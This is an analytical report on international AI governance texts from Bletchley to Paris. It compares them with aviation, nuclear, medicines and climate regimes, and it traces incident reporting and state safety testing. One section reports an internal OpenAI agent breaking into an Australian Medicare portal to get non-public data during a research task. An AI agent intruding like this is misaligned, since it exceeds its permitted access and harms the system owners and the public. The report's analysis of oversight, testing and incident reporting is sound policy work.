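# Borrowed precedents in international AI texts, from Bletchley to Paris

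## The older regimes offered as models, and how to recognise them in a text

Between October 2023 and February 2025, governments agreed five sets of international texts on artificial intelligence: a code of conduct from the G7 group of industrial democracies, a declaration at Bletchley Park in England, a treaty of the Council of Europe (a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union), a group of documents at a summit in Seoul, and a statement at a summit in Paris. Officials, researchers and company heads were already proposing that governments handle AI as they handle uranium, airliners, medicines, weapons, climate science or human rights. An older regime offered as a model is called a precedent here. To find out how much of any precedent reached the five texts, a reader needs to know how the older regimes work and to have a consistent way to tell borrowing from coincidence.

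### How the older regimes work

As a rule, nobody may sell a new medicine or put a new type of airliner into service until a public authority accepts the company's evidence as good enough. The evidence for a medicine comes from laboratory work and then trials on people, while the evidence for an aircraft comes from engineering analysis, ground tests and test flights. In aviation and nuclear power, the evidence often takes the form of a safety case. *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector* (2025) describes this as an extended analysis of a design against the regulator's requirements, with the components sorted by how much they matter to safety. It also mentions a discussion, begun at the UK's AI Safety Institute, about writing safety cases for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones of the day.

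The aviation model covers the response to accidents as well as permission, and *Beyond Training* (2026) identifies that response as the part most useful for AI. Independent bodies investigate accidents. Incident reporting is separate from decisions about who pays, so people report more because they are not also admitting fault.

Under nuclear safeguards, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the declaration on site, and the agency reports its findings to its member states. Afina and Lewis (2023) explain in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that safeguards are meant to ensure that states without nuclear weapons do not move material from power plants and research reactors into military programmes. Inspectors can check this because plutonium, highly enriched uranium and tritium have measurable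 signatures, and even minute traces are detectable. Afina and Lewis call the agency's record extraordinarily successful, with Iraq in the late 1980s as the exception, while others stress its trouble with enforcement. These judgments are compatible because the agency is much better equipped to find violations than to stop them.

Under weapons non-proliferation, which overlaps with safeguards but has its own logic, states that have the means of making a weapon deny them to others. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) gives the example of United States nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries, under which the partner receives reactor fuel and in return agrees not to enrich uranium itself. The AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) describes the whole regime as an export cartel that works only while its members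 control something nobody can get elsewhere.

In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), experts weigh the published climate science and set out what is known and how confidently. The panel does no research of its own, and it cannot inspect anyone or forbid anything. Governments take part in approving the summaries and then decide for themselves what to do about them.

Human-rights impact assessment starts with the people a project might harm. A company or public body asks whose rights are at risk, how severe and likely the harm is, and what those people think about it. It then changes its plans, keeps a record, monitors the results and repeats the assessment. Article 16 of the convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius contains most of these steps. An impact assessment normally produces a record and a reason to act, unlike aviation certification,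 which produces a permit that an aircraft needs before it may fly.

### Whether the comparisons help

Much of the argument about precedents concerns the nuclear one. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about AI, and collected the usual objections to the analogy: AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology, software is hard to detect, private firms lead the field, and there is no agreement on how large the danger is. Klyman and Piliero add that a reactor can run without producing bomb-grade material, which gives inspectors a boundary to watch. AI models have no such boundary, because a system that helps a chemist find a drug could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. By their count, firms produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023, while governments produced two.

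Safeguards and export controls both need a physical input that outsiders can count and withhold, and for AI the only serious candidate is the advanced chip. Klyman and Piliero reject most of the nuclear analogy but accept this part, noting that training a leading model takes a great deal of specialised hardware and that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. The commentary in AI Frontiers disputes even this part, citing reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China and better algorithms that need less hardware. Hatz, however, cites research on arms-control verification concluding that an AI treaty might be manageable to verify if inspectors concentrated on chips and left software alone. Evidence about supply chains could in principle settle this dispute, even if people still disagreed about whether AI is like a bomb.

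The critics mostly offer another analogy instead. Afina and Lewis suggest the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, and the IPCC as models. The AI Frontiers commentary also suggests the FDA, along with the UN's civil aviation body and the Convention on the Law of the Sea. Klyman and Piliero prefer agreements that restrict conduct rather than the technology, such as the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which each navy warns the other of dangerous manoeuvres. All three object to the nuclear precedent in particular but still rely on precedents.

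*AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, from the Institute for Law & AI, expresses a more general scepticism about analogies. It lists 55 for AI, from brains to electricity to alien minds, and traces how they steer policy. It cites a 2011 experiment in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Most people in both groups favoured law and order, but the majority was smaller among those who read "virus", who gave more weight to public-health-style measures. The review argues that institutional analogies also shape opinion. Someone who proposes an "IAEA for AI" or an "IPCC for AI" has already taken a position, often without noticing, on which of AI's problems need global treatment and whether a new body could work. Treating AI as a product also assumes that product-safety law fits, although such law may miss dangers that arise during development.

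The Rockefeller Foundation complains that the phrase "an FDA for AI" emphasizes some features of AI and hides others. *Analysis of key AI analogies*, a forum post comparing seven analogies, goes furthest, arguing that no precedent closely matches AI across the fifty or more dimensions that matter for governing it. That is probably true, but it is less damaging to the use of precedents than it sounds, because hardly anyone proposes copying a regime in fifty respects. *Beyond Training* makes the milder claim that each historical model offers partial lessons but none is a complete template.

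Hatz defends analogies as useful even where the two fields differ, because they supply concepts, provide warnings and make radical ideas respectable enough to discuss. The theory of nuclear deterrence, for example, has given AI strategists a vocabulary for rivalry between states. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, failed partly because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to make American dominance permanent, and an AI plan that locks in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. This defence is persuasive but limited in two ways. Hatz included only works that engage with a nuclear case in order to learn from it, so a favourable verdict on the analogies was likely from the start. The benefits Hatz describes also apply to people thinking about policy, whereas a negotiator drafting a clause needs something closer to a template,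 and the differences between the fields matter when drafting one.

### A rule for reading the texts

Commentators often see a familiar word in a new agreement and claim that its drafters took it from aviation or arms control. To keep such claims in check, this report sorts every supposed borrowing under one of four headings. This classification is the report's own, and no court or foreign ministry uses it.

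- *Named precedent*: the governments cite, in the text itself, a treaty or institution from another field.
- *Traceable borrowing*: the text contains a mechanism without its source, but the sponsors or drafters stated publicly where it came from, in a speech, say, or an official commentary.
- *Resemblance*: a mechanism or a word looks like one from another field, and there is no evidence that anyone took it from there.
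- *Absent*: people put the idea forward and none of the five texts contains it. Licensing, which Sam Altman of OpenAI among others favoured, is one case, and an international agency, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres among others suggested, is another.

Resemblance is the default. A claim moves up from there only when somebody produces the citation or the statement.

The G7's code of conduct, drawn up under the name Hiroshima Process, shows why a default is useful. Its first action lists risks that developers should test for, including that a single event might set off "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" reaching as far as an entire city. "Chain reaction" can be ordinary English for one failure causing the next, as in a banking crisis or a motorway pile-up, and the sentence fits that sense, though the phrase, the city and the name Hiroshima may together suggest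 a nuclear origin. The same list mentions nuclear weapons, but as something a model might help people build. The code cites no nuclear treaty and copies no nuclear procedure, so the phrase is a resemblance.

The Seoul ministers, by contrast, name their precedent explicitly. In paragraph 1.3 of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), they recognise that a model might help non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, to obtain chemical or biological weapons. They then cite UN Security Council Resolution 1540 by number, alongside the treaties that ban those weapons.

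The Seoul ministers' statement still does not copy the mechanism of Resolution 1540, which the Security Council adopted in 2004. A mechanism consists of someone who must act, something they must do, someone who checks, and a consequence. Resolution 1540 has most of these parts. Every state must pass and enforce laws that keep weapons of mass destruction away from non-state actors, and a committee of the Council follows what states do. No government at Seoul promised a law to keep dangerous AI models away from the same groups, and no committee will check whether governments have passed one. The ministers affirmed "the continuing importance of acting consistently with" existing law and added that each state should do so according to its own obligations, so every state's duties stayed the same.

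Governments may therefore cite a treaty without copying anything from it, or copy a working procedure without naming its source. The rule can also miss precedents that served as warnings, as Hatz's point about them implies. If drafters left something out because they remembered how the Baruch Plan ended, that precedent shaped the text, but no wording in it shows the influence.

### The five sets of texts

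The texts differ in who endorsed them, and some of the counts need care. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) lists 28 countries, including China, and the European Union. According to the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement a day later, but China did not sign either text. The ten countries that signed the leaders' declaration and the EU also endorsed its annex on safety science, which is reproduced in the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024).

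The Paris statement, as published on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens with a reference to participants from over 100 countries, but fewer countries signed it. The Brussels Times (2025), in *Paris Summit*, reported 58 signatory countries on the day, not including the United States or the United Kingdom. Two days after the summit, Climate Action (2025), in *Leaders from Government, Business and International Organisations make Commitment to Sustainable AI*, put the number at 61, plus the EU and the African Union Commission.

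| Text | Date | Who agreed | Whom it addresses | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima code of conduct | October 2023 | The G7 | Organisations developing the most advanced AI | None; "voluntary guidance" |
| Bletchley Declaration | 1–2 November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | The governments themselves, with requests to developers | None; political declaration |
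| Seoul Declaration and annex | 21 May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | The governments themselves | None; political declaration |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | The governments themselves, with requests to developers | None; political statement |
| Council of Europe convention | Opened for signature 5 September 2024 | Council of Europe members and other states that sign | States, which must in turn deal with private actors | Treaty, binding on the states that become parties once it is in force |
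| Paris statement | 10–11 February 2025 | 58 countries on the day, 61 soon after, with the EU and the African Union Commission | The signatories themselves | None; political statement |

Only one row of the table contains a treaty. The Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) records that EU member states endorsed the Paris statement on 6 February, four days before the summit opened, under the heading "Approval of an NBI" (non-binding instrument).

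### Why the verbs matter

Diplomats choose verbs carefully, since the verb often reflects the compromise they reached. In a treaty, "shall" creates a duty. The standard formula of the Council of Europe convention is "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", and a state that joins and does nothing is in breach. Negotiators can also weaken a "shall". Under Article 15, parties "shall seek to ensure" that people know when they are dealing with a machine, which is a duty to try. Under Article 13, on supervised environments for testing AI, each party "is called upon" to act, which creates no duty.

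Political declarations use a weaker scale of verbs, most of which appear in the Bletchley text. To "resolve" is to announce a joint intention, as the governments did when they resolved to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety. To "encourage" is to ask somebody else to act. The governments encouraged developers to be open about how they plan to measure and limit harmful capabilities, but a developer who declines breaks no promise. To "note" is to record that something exists. The governments noted the relevance of cooperation on codes of conduct, two days after the G7 had issued one, without committing to follow it. To "affirm" is to state a shared belief. In the Seoul Declaration, which the UK government also published, the leaders "welcome", "call for" and "advocate", none of which is a commitment they could later be accused of breaking.

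A strong verb can mislead when the document around it has no legal force. In the Hiroshima code, states "must" abide by their obligations under international human rights law. Those obligations come from the human rights treaties they have joined, and would bind them without the code. Elsewhere in the code, "organizations commit" to attend to particular risks, but the G7 governments wrote that sentence, not the AI developers it refers to.

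## The Hiroshima code of conduct: public reports and incident reporting

On 30 October 2023 the G7 governments published the Hiroshima Process code of conduct, which lists eleven actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems. They presented it as a stopgap, asking developers to follow it "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". They also called it a living document and promised updates. The *Documents of Achievement* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications has entries up to Canada's 2025 G7 presidency, but its version of the code still has the original wording.

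### What developers should do

Under action 1, developers should have their systems tested by both their own staff and independent outsiders. The tests should take place in secure environments at several checkpoints in a system's life, especially before release. One method is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the model do harm. Developers should also record their data, processes and decisions so that a fault can be traced to its origin.

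The code lists fairly concrete risks to test for: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber capabilities, interference with critical infrastructure, models that copy themselves or train other models, bias, and disinformation. Testing is meant to ensure that systems "do not pose unreasonable risks", but the G7 did not explain when a risk becomes unreasonable, and a developer whose test goes badly need only apply "appropriate mitigation". The code also gives no public authority a right to see the model or the results. State testing bodies entered the international texts two days later, at Bletchley.

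Under action 2, developers should watch for vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse after they release a system, and keep records of the incidents people report to them. The G7 encourages them to reward outsiders who find weaknesses.

Under Action 3, a developer should publish a transparency report for every significant new release. The report should give details of safety evaluations, the system's important limitations, its effects on matters such as privacy and fairness, and the results of red-teaming. It should also set out "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", roughly as the leaflet in a box of pills does. However, a medicines regulator checks the leaflet before the pills go on sale, whereas an AI developer writes and publishes its report alone.

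In Action 5, the G7 asked organisations to adopt risk-management policies, disclose them, update them and teach them to staff. It did not specify their contents or ask for thresholds, which governments took up at Seoul the following year.

Action 6 covers security, especially of model weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model on other hardware and try to remove its safeguards. Developers should therefore keep them in a secure environment with limited access, manage vulnerabilities, and run a programme to detect insiders who might leak them. The only standard in the text is the protection a company gives its "most valuable intellectual property and trade secrets", although these measures may seem similar to the rules for guarding plutonium. A company that guards its secrets badly therefore has a low standard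 to meet.

The remaining actions are looser. Developers should label AI-generated content, for example with watermarks (7), prioritize research on risks (8), build systems that help with problems such as climate change and health (9), contribute to technical standards (10), and protect personal data and intellectual property in the data they put into their models (11). Action 4, on sharing information and reporting incidents, needs separate treatment because the aviation precedent would have been most useful there.

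The code comes closest to a prohibition in its preamble. The G7 told organisations not to build or release systems in ways that weaken democracy, help terrorists or criminals, or create "substantial risks" to people's safety and rights, and called such conduct "not acceptable". Nobody could apply this clause as it stands, because it gives no measure of "substantial" and no procedure for deciding when a system's danger outweighs its use. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps people who repair them as well as people who exploit them, as the G7 acknowledged in action 1. The clause leaves the developer of such a model to judge whether it is acceptable.

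The code cites two precedents, from human rights and business conduct. Under the code, private companies' activities "should be in line with" frameworks such as the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises. (The OECD, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, is a policy body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies.) But the G7 did not include either document's procedures in the code's eleven actions.

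### Wording from the White House

Much of the code's language had appeared three months earlier, in the eight voluntary commitments that seven companies made to the Biden administration in July 2023. The text of those commitments, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), matches the code almost word for word in several places. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists the companies as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) announced that eight more had joined in September.

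| Subject | White House, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | "Chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks", with a mention of non-state actors |
| Cyber attack | "aid vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | The same phrase, with "enable" for "aid" |
| Self-replication | Models that "make copies of themselves" | The same, plus models "training other models" |
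| Rewards for finding faults | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | The same phrase |
| Leaks by staff | "robust insider threat detection program" | The same phrase |
| Incidents | No mention | "reporting of incidents" |

In the same document the White House promised to work with allies on "a strong international code of conduct". That promise and the shared phrases leave little doubt that the G7 drafters started from the White House commitments. The commitments came from the same field and were hardly older than the code, so they are not a precedent in the sense used here, but they show that some older ideas reached the G7 second-hand. The White House suggested that companies could include AI in their "existing bug bounty programs", under which software firms pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Because a leading sponsor of the code had publicly pointed to these programs, the rewards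 in action 2 count as a modest but traceable borrowing from software security.

In the American text, the companies had promised red-teaming for major public releases. The G7 code extended testing to a system's whole life.

The G7 also made its code looser than the White House commitments. Companies "commit" throughout the White House document, whereas most of the code uses "should", "are encouraged to" and "as appropriate". Where the American commitments mention particular models, they apply to generative models more powerful than any then released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, so a company could work out whether its next model was covered. The code has no such test for "the most advanced AI systems". The commitments also had signatories, so a journalist could ask Microsoft whether it had kept its promise of July 2023. No company had promised to follow the code on the day the G7 published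 it.

### Reporting incidents without a duty

The G7 went further on incident reporting than the White House commitments, which never use the word "incident". Action 4 asks developers to "work towards" sharing information and reporting incidents among themselves and with industry, governments, civil society and academia. The information includes evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. Developers should share it with "relevant public authorities, as appropriate".

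The European Union's Regulation 376/2014 on reporting in civil aviation shows what a full reporting regime contains. Pilots, engineers, air traffic controllers and the organisations they work for must report listed kinds of safety occurrence. The organisation must report to its aviation authority within 72 hours of learning of the event. Employers may not punish staff for what they report, except in cases of wilful misconduct or the most serious recklessness.

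Action 4 contains none of this. Its wording, "work towards", creates no duty. The possible recipients of reports include practically everyone, and the G7 did not say whether the "relevant" authority is the one where the developer is based or the one where the damage occurred. The action sets no deadline, and the code does not define an incident. The only protection is for the company's intellectual property, not for employees who raise the alarm. The reporting clause therefore resembles aviation's only in name, and there is no sign that anyone borrowed it from there.

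The missing parts also depend on one another. If no rule binds its rivals and nothing protects candid reporting, a company that reports early exposes itself to lawsuits and bad publicity that a competitor can avoid by staying silent. A deadline also does little without a designated recipient, because a report can arrive on time and still go to the wrong people.

### The OECD questionnaire

The G7 governments had promised in the code's preamble to develop tools for monitoring it. They turned to the OECD in 2024, under Italy's presidency, and it launched a questionnaire on 7 February 2025. According to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, the questions follow the code's eleven actions and ask organisations about their practices in areas such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Business at OECD's *Statement on the G7 Hiroshima AI Process Reporting Framework*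 (2025) notes that leading AI developers informed the design, so some of the companies being monitored helped decide the questions.

Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names thirteen companies that agreed at the start to take part, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several large Japanese firms. The OECD's launch notice (2025) gave 15 April 2025 as the first deadline and said organisations could submit at any time after that. The OECD publishes the answers and encourages yearly updates. According to CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation*, the OECD emphasises that a place on its list is neither an endorsement nor a certificate. Readers can now compare what companies write about themselves, but they have to take it largely on trust.

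The OECD announced the first 19 reports in *A milestone in international AI transparency*, and the round eventually produced 25. Its study of the reports, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, came out in September 2025. Zawya's *OECD report finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers* (2025) summarises the study as finding that leading developers were taking significant steps to make their systems more robust and secure, and that many were working on more sophisticated evaluation methods. That may well be true, but the evidence comes from organisations that volunteered to describe their own practices, and developers with poor practices had good reason not to take part. According to *Reporting Framework*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, participants also found the exercise useful internally, which suggests that some of its value lies in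 making companies write down their procedures.

In May 2026 the OECD published a shorter version of the questionnaire that smaller firms could manage, open to organisations that deploy AI as well as those that build it. The OECD (2026) announced that more than 50 companies had by then pledged to complete the questionnaire. That is more than twice the 25 reports from the first round, though making a pledge takes less work than completing a report. The OECD set 1 September 2026 as the cut-off for its next analysis.

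The framework gave the code a public list of organisations willing to answer for their conduct under it, which the code had lacked. It did not fix action 4, because a company that fills in the questionnaire explains how it handles incidents in general, perhaps once a year, rather than telling a government about a specific incident soon after it happens.

### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had signed the White House commitments, pledged to complete the OECD questionnaire and supplied one of the reports in the OECD's study, so its conduct after a 2026 incident in Australia is a fair test of action 4. One case cannot show how often such delays occur, but this one is unusually well documented because an Australian minister released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in November.

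Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from those documents. An internal OpenAI agent, running without the usual safeguards of public models, was assigned to research medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. Early on 19 June, Australian time (other accounts give 18 June), it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, by making the server carry out instructions sent through the public interface. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later told the government that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file, and that there was no evidence of access to patient records.

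OpenAI did not notice the incident at the time. Its security team had recorded it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff there opened the message the next afternoon, during a daily check of the inbox. The news reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator nine days after the email. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

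It is hard to say that OpenAI fell short of the code. Action 2 deals with incidents after deployment, and this agent was internal. Action 4 covers the whole life of a system, but OpenAI did share information with a public authority, and it offered a briefing and supporting evidence. The words "as appropriate" can cover a four-week wait and the use of a public inbox.

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese was deeply disappointed by OpenAI's delay in giving notice. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), OpenAI said it had wanted to give agencies a detailed account once its investigation was complete, but conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. A company can therefore follow the reporting clause and still give notice later than it admits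 it should have.

An aviation-style rule would have shortened part of the delay. The email came 84 days after the break-in, counting from 18 June. For about 55 of those days, OpenAI did not know, or at least had not recorded, what its agent had done, and a reporting deadline cannot start before anyone is aware of the event. Only better monitoring by OpenAI or the Australian government, whose own systems also missed the intrusion, would have shortened that period. A deadline could have shortened the other 29 days. Under a 72-hour deadline starting on 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, incomplete but nearly four weeks earlier. A designated recipient might then have saved much of the nine days the message spent being passed up through the government.

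At the time, companies had complete discretion over whether to disclose such incidents, as Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* points out. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring reports. Their support makes sense because a rule that binds every developer removes the disadvantage of disclosing incidents when competitors do not. A parliamentary committee went further that month and recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

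On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review by its own agencies. Press reports, including The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026), described mandatory reporting. But the recommendation, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is only that the government should "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", covering misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents caused by agents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) found no new duty and no start date in the published review.

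The measures ministers announced alongside it come closer to a full reporting regime. They plan a regulator that could penalise companies that do not "rapidly" notify the government of cyber security incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. Head Topics reports that companies that notify in good time can expect some protection from penalties, and that national standards due by the end of 2026 would set out how to notify. The government plans to legislate in 2027. When it announced the measures, it had not said how soon companies would have to report.

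## The Bletchley Declaration: safety testing

On 1 November 2023, two days after the G7 published its code, a larger group of governments opened a summit at Bletchley Park and agreed a short declaration on AI and its risks. They wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional", and that they were especially concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology.

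The Bletchley Declaration names no precedent, although other fields have treaties and inspectorates to prevent catastrophes. The only outside instrument it cites is the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, as something AI could help to achieve. It also includes the idea of safety testing, which a smaller group of governments and companies took further the next day.

### What 28 countries could accept

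The governments affirmed that developers of frontier AI have "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, and listed safety testing first among the ways to meet it. This affirmation is not binding, so developers still decide what to test and face no consequences under the declaration for testing badly. The governments encouraged, but did not require, transparency about developers' plans. They did not extend this to test results, so a company could publish its plan and withhold the results.

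The governments were just as careful about their own obligations. They promised no new organisation and referred five times to "existing" forums, each time adding "other relevant initiatives". Countries could classify risks "based on national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", and the Declaration repeats that phrase where it describes the policies they would build. Those policies include tools for safety testing and public-sector expertise, so the Declaration treats state testing as part of each country's own policy. On frontier risks, the governments resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act", which leaves each of them to judge when action is appropriate.

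The wording suggests why such different governments could sign. China could do so without accepting foreign inspectors or a foreign definition of a dangerous model. The United States, home to most of the leading developers, could endorse a strong statement of those companies' responsibility without passing a law, and the text also recommends considering a "pro-innovation" approach. The EU was negotiating its AI Act, which sorts AI systems by risk, and the clause on classification allowed this without requiring other countries to do the same. The governments also welcomed policies that would help poorer countries build their own AI capacity.

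In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Rishi Sunak (2023), the UK's prime minister and the summit's host, said that some people had opposed inviting China, that others had thought an agreement with it impossible, and that both groups were wrong. He was right, but the agreement required very little of anyone. Its value lay in its description of the danger, which both China and the United States had endorsed.

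### The agreement of 2 November

Sunak got a more specific text on testing from a smaller meeting on the summit's second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records the outcome, which ten countries, the EU and ten companies supported. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The companies included Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind (counted separately from Google), Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Neither China nor any Chinese company took part.

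In his speech that day, Sunak said that until then only the companies developing new models had tested them for safety. "That must change," he said. The UK government's press release, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), quotes him as saying, "We shouldn't rely on them to mark their own homework". It describes the agreement as a move away from leaving companies solely responsible for determining whether their models are safe.

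In the session statement, governments recognised "their increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries. They said the tests should take place before and after deployment and cover national security, public safety and harm to society. They planned to invest in their own testing capacity, to share results, if it was safe to do so, with countries where a model would be deployed, and to develop shared standards "in due course". They set no pass mark and gave no government the power to stop a release. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) called the agreement non-binding.

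The statement gives the leading role in external testing to the country where a model is developed, a detail that became important later. Britain was about to set up the first large state testing body, but that body would mostly test American models, so its work depended on the goodwill of American companies and the US government.

Sunak's speech gives no evidence that the organisers borrowed the idea of state testing from aviation or medicine, where public bodies also examine products before release. He credited the climate panel with inspiring the expert report commissioned at the summit, but for testing he mentioned only the G7's Hiroshima process and the Global Partnership on AI, both of which belong to AI policy. Under the rule used here, state testing is therefore a resemblance rather than a borrowing.

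Some participants already wanted more. Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, said in the UK press release that voluntary commitments would mean little "without more accountability". Ursula von der Leyen, President of the European Commission, asked for accepted testing procedures, an investigation of every significant incident and a system of alerts. Aviation works in much the same way, although she did not mention it. According to a report on Newswav (2023), Sunak himself expected that "binding requirements" would probably be needed, but he thought governments should first move quickly without laws.

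### The institutes and their network

The UK launched its AI Safety Institute (AISI) at the summit and tasked it with being ready to assess the next generation of models. AISI reported in February 2024 that it had begun testing models before their release. That June, Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which AISI had tested beforehand.

In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation. Cronicaweb's *Keir Starmer elige seguridad de inteligencia artificial sobre preocupaciones de seguridad 'despierta'*, a Spanish-language report, said that the institute would stop working on bias and freedom of speech and concentrate on the most serious risks. The report presented the change as part of an effort by Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer, to get closer to the Trump administration.

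The American institute had a similar history. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it on 1 November 2023, according to CSIS's *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, formally set it up the following February. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it their models before and after public release. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, describes the agreements as memoranda of understanding with no legal force.

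The Trump administration renamed the body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. A consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations that supports NIST's work lost the word "safety" from its name in May 2026. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described this as a continuing shift in approach. On paper, the work changed less than the new name suggests, since the consortium's six new task groups include one on chemical and biological security and one that covers bias.

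American testing also expanded under the new name. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI evaluate their models before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their earlier agreements to fit the administration's priorities. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, published by Tom's Hardware, counted these five companies as the major American frontier developers. All five took part voluntarily.

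The two institutes signed a partnership in April 2024 and late that year published joint pre-release evaluations of two models, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. Governments had announced wider cooperation at Seoul, and in November 2024 institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched the network in San Francisco, according to the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Kenya was the only African founder, and China was not a founding member.

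The network has mostly worked on testing methods. In July 2025 AISI published the results of a joint exercise on AI agents, models that carry out computer tasks on their own. The exercise covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. At a meeting in San Diego in December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science and made the UK coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) highlighted the word dropped from the name. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* reports that the members met again in Seoul in July 2026 and issued a document on best practice.

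Rebecca Finlay, who heads the non-profit Partnership on AI, considers the network one of the most tangible results of the AI summits. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, also complains that policymakers still lack verified measurements and technical standards, and compares their position to regulating road safety without agreed crash tests. The two judgments are compatible because the governments at Bletchley promised to work towards shared methods and then shared standards, and after three years the network had produced many methods but few standards.

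### Testing beside aircraft certification

Government testing of AI and aircraft certification both happen before the public uses the product, and both involve outside experts. But they differ at each step that gives a certificate its force.

An airliner's manufacturer knows most of the tests years in advance because the aviation authority publishes the requirements. American rules, for example, require that everyone aboard a full airliner can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits. The authority writes special conditions for features that the existing rules do not cover. No published rule specifies which tests a new AI model must undergo. The developer chooses and runs its own tests, and the institute chooses others, which it replaces as models improve.

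AISI has little choice but to keep changing its tests, because they go out of date quickly. It spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with realistic defences, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. In December of that year, Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reported that the model had broken in on all 12 of its attempts. A fixed list of tests drawn up at Bletchley would probably have been too easy long before then.

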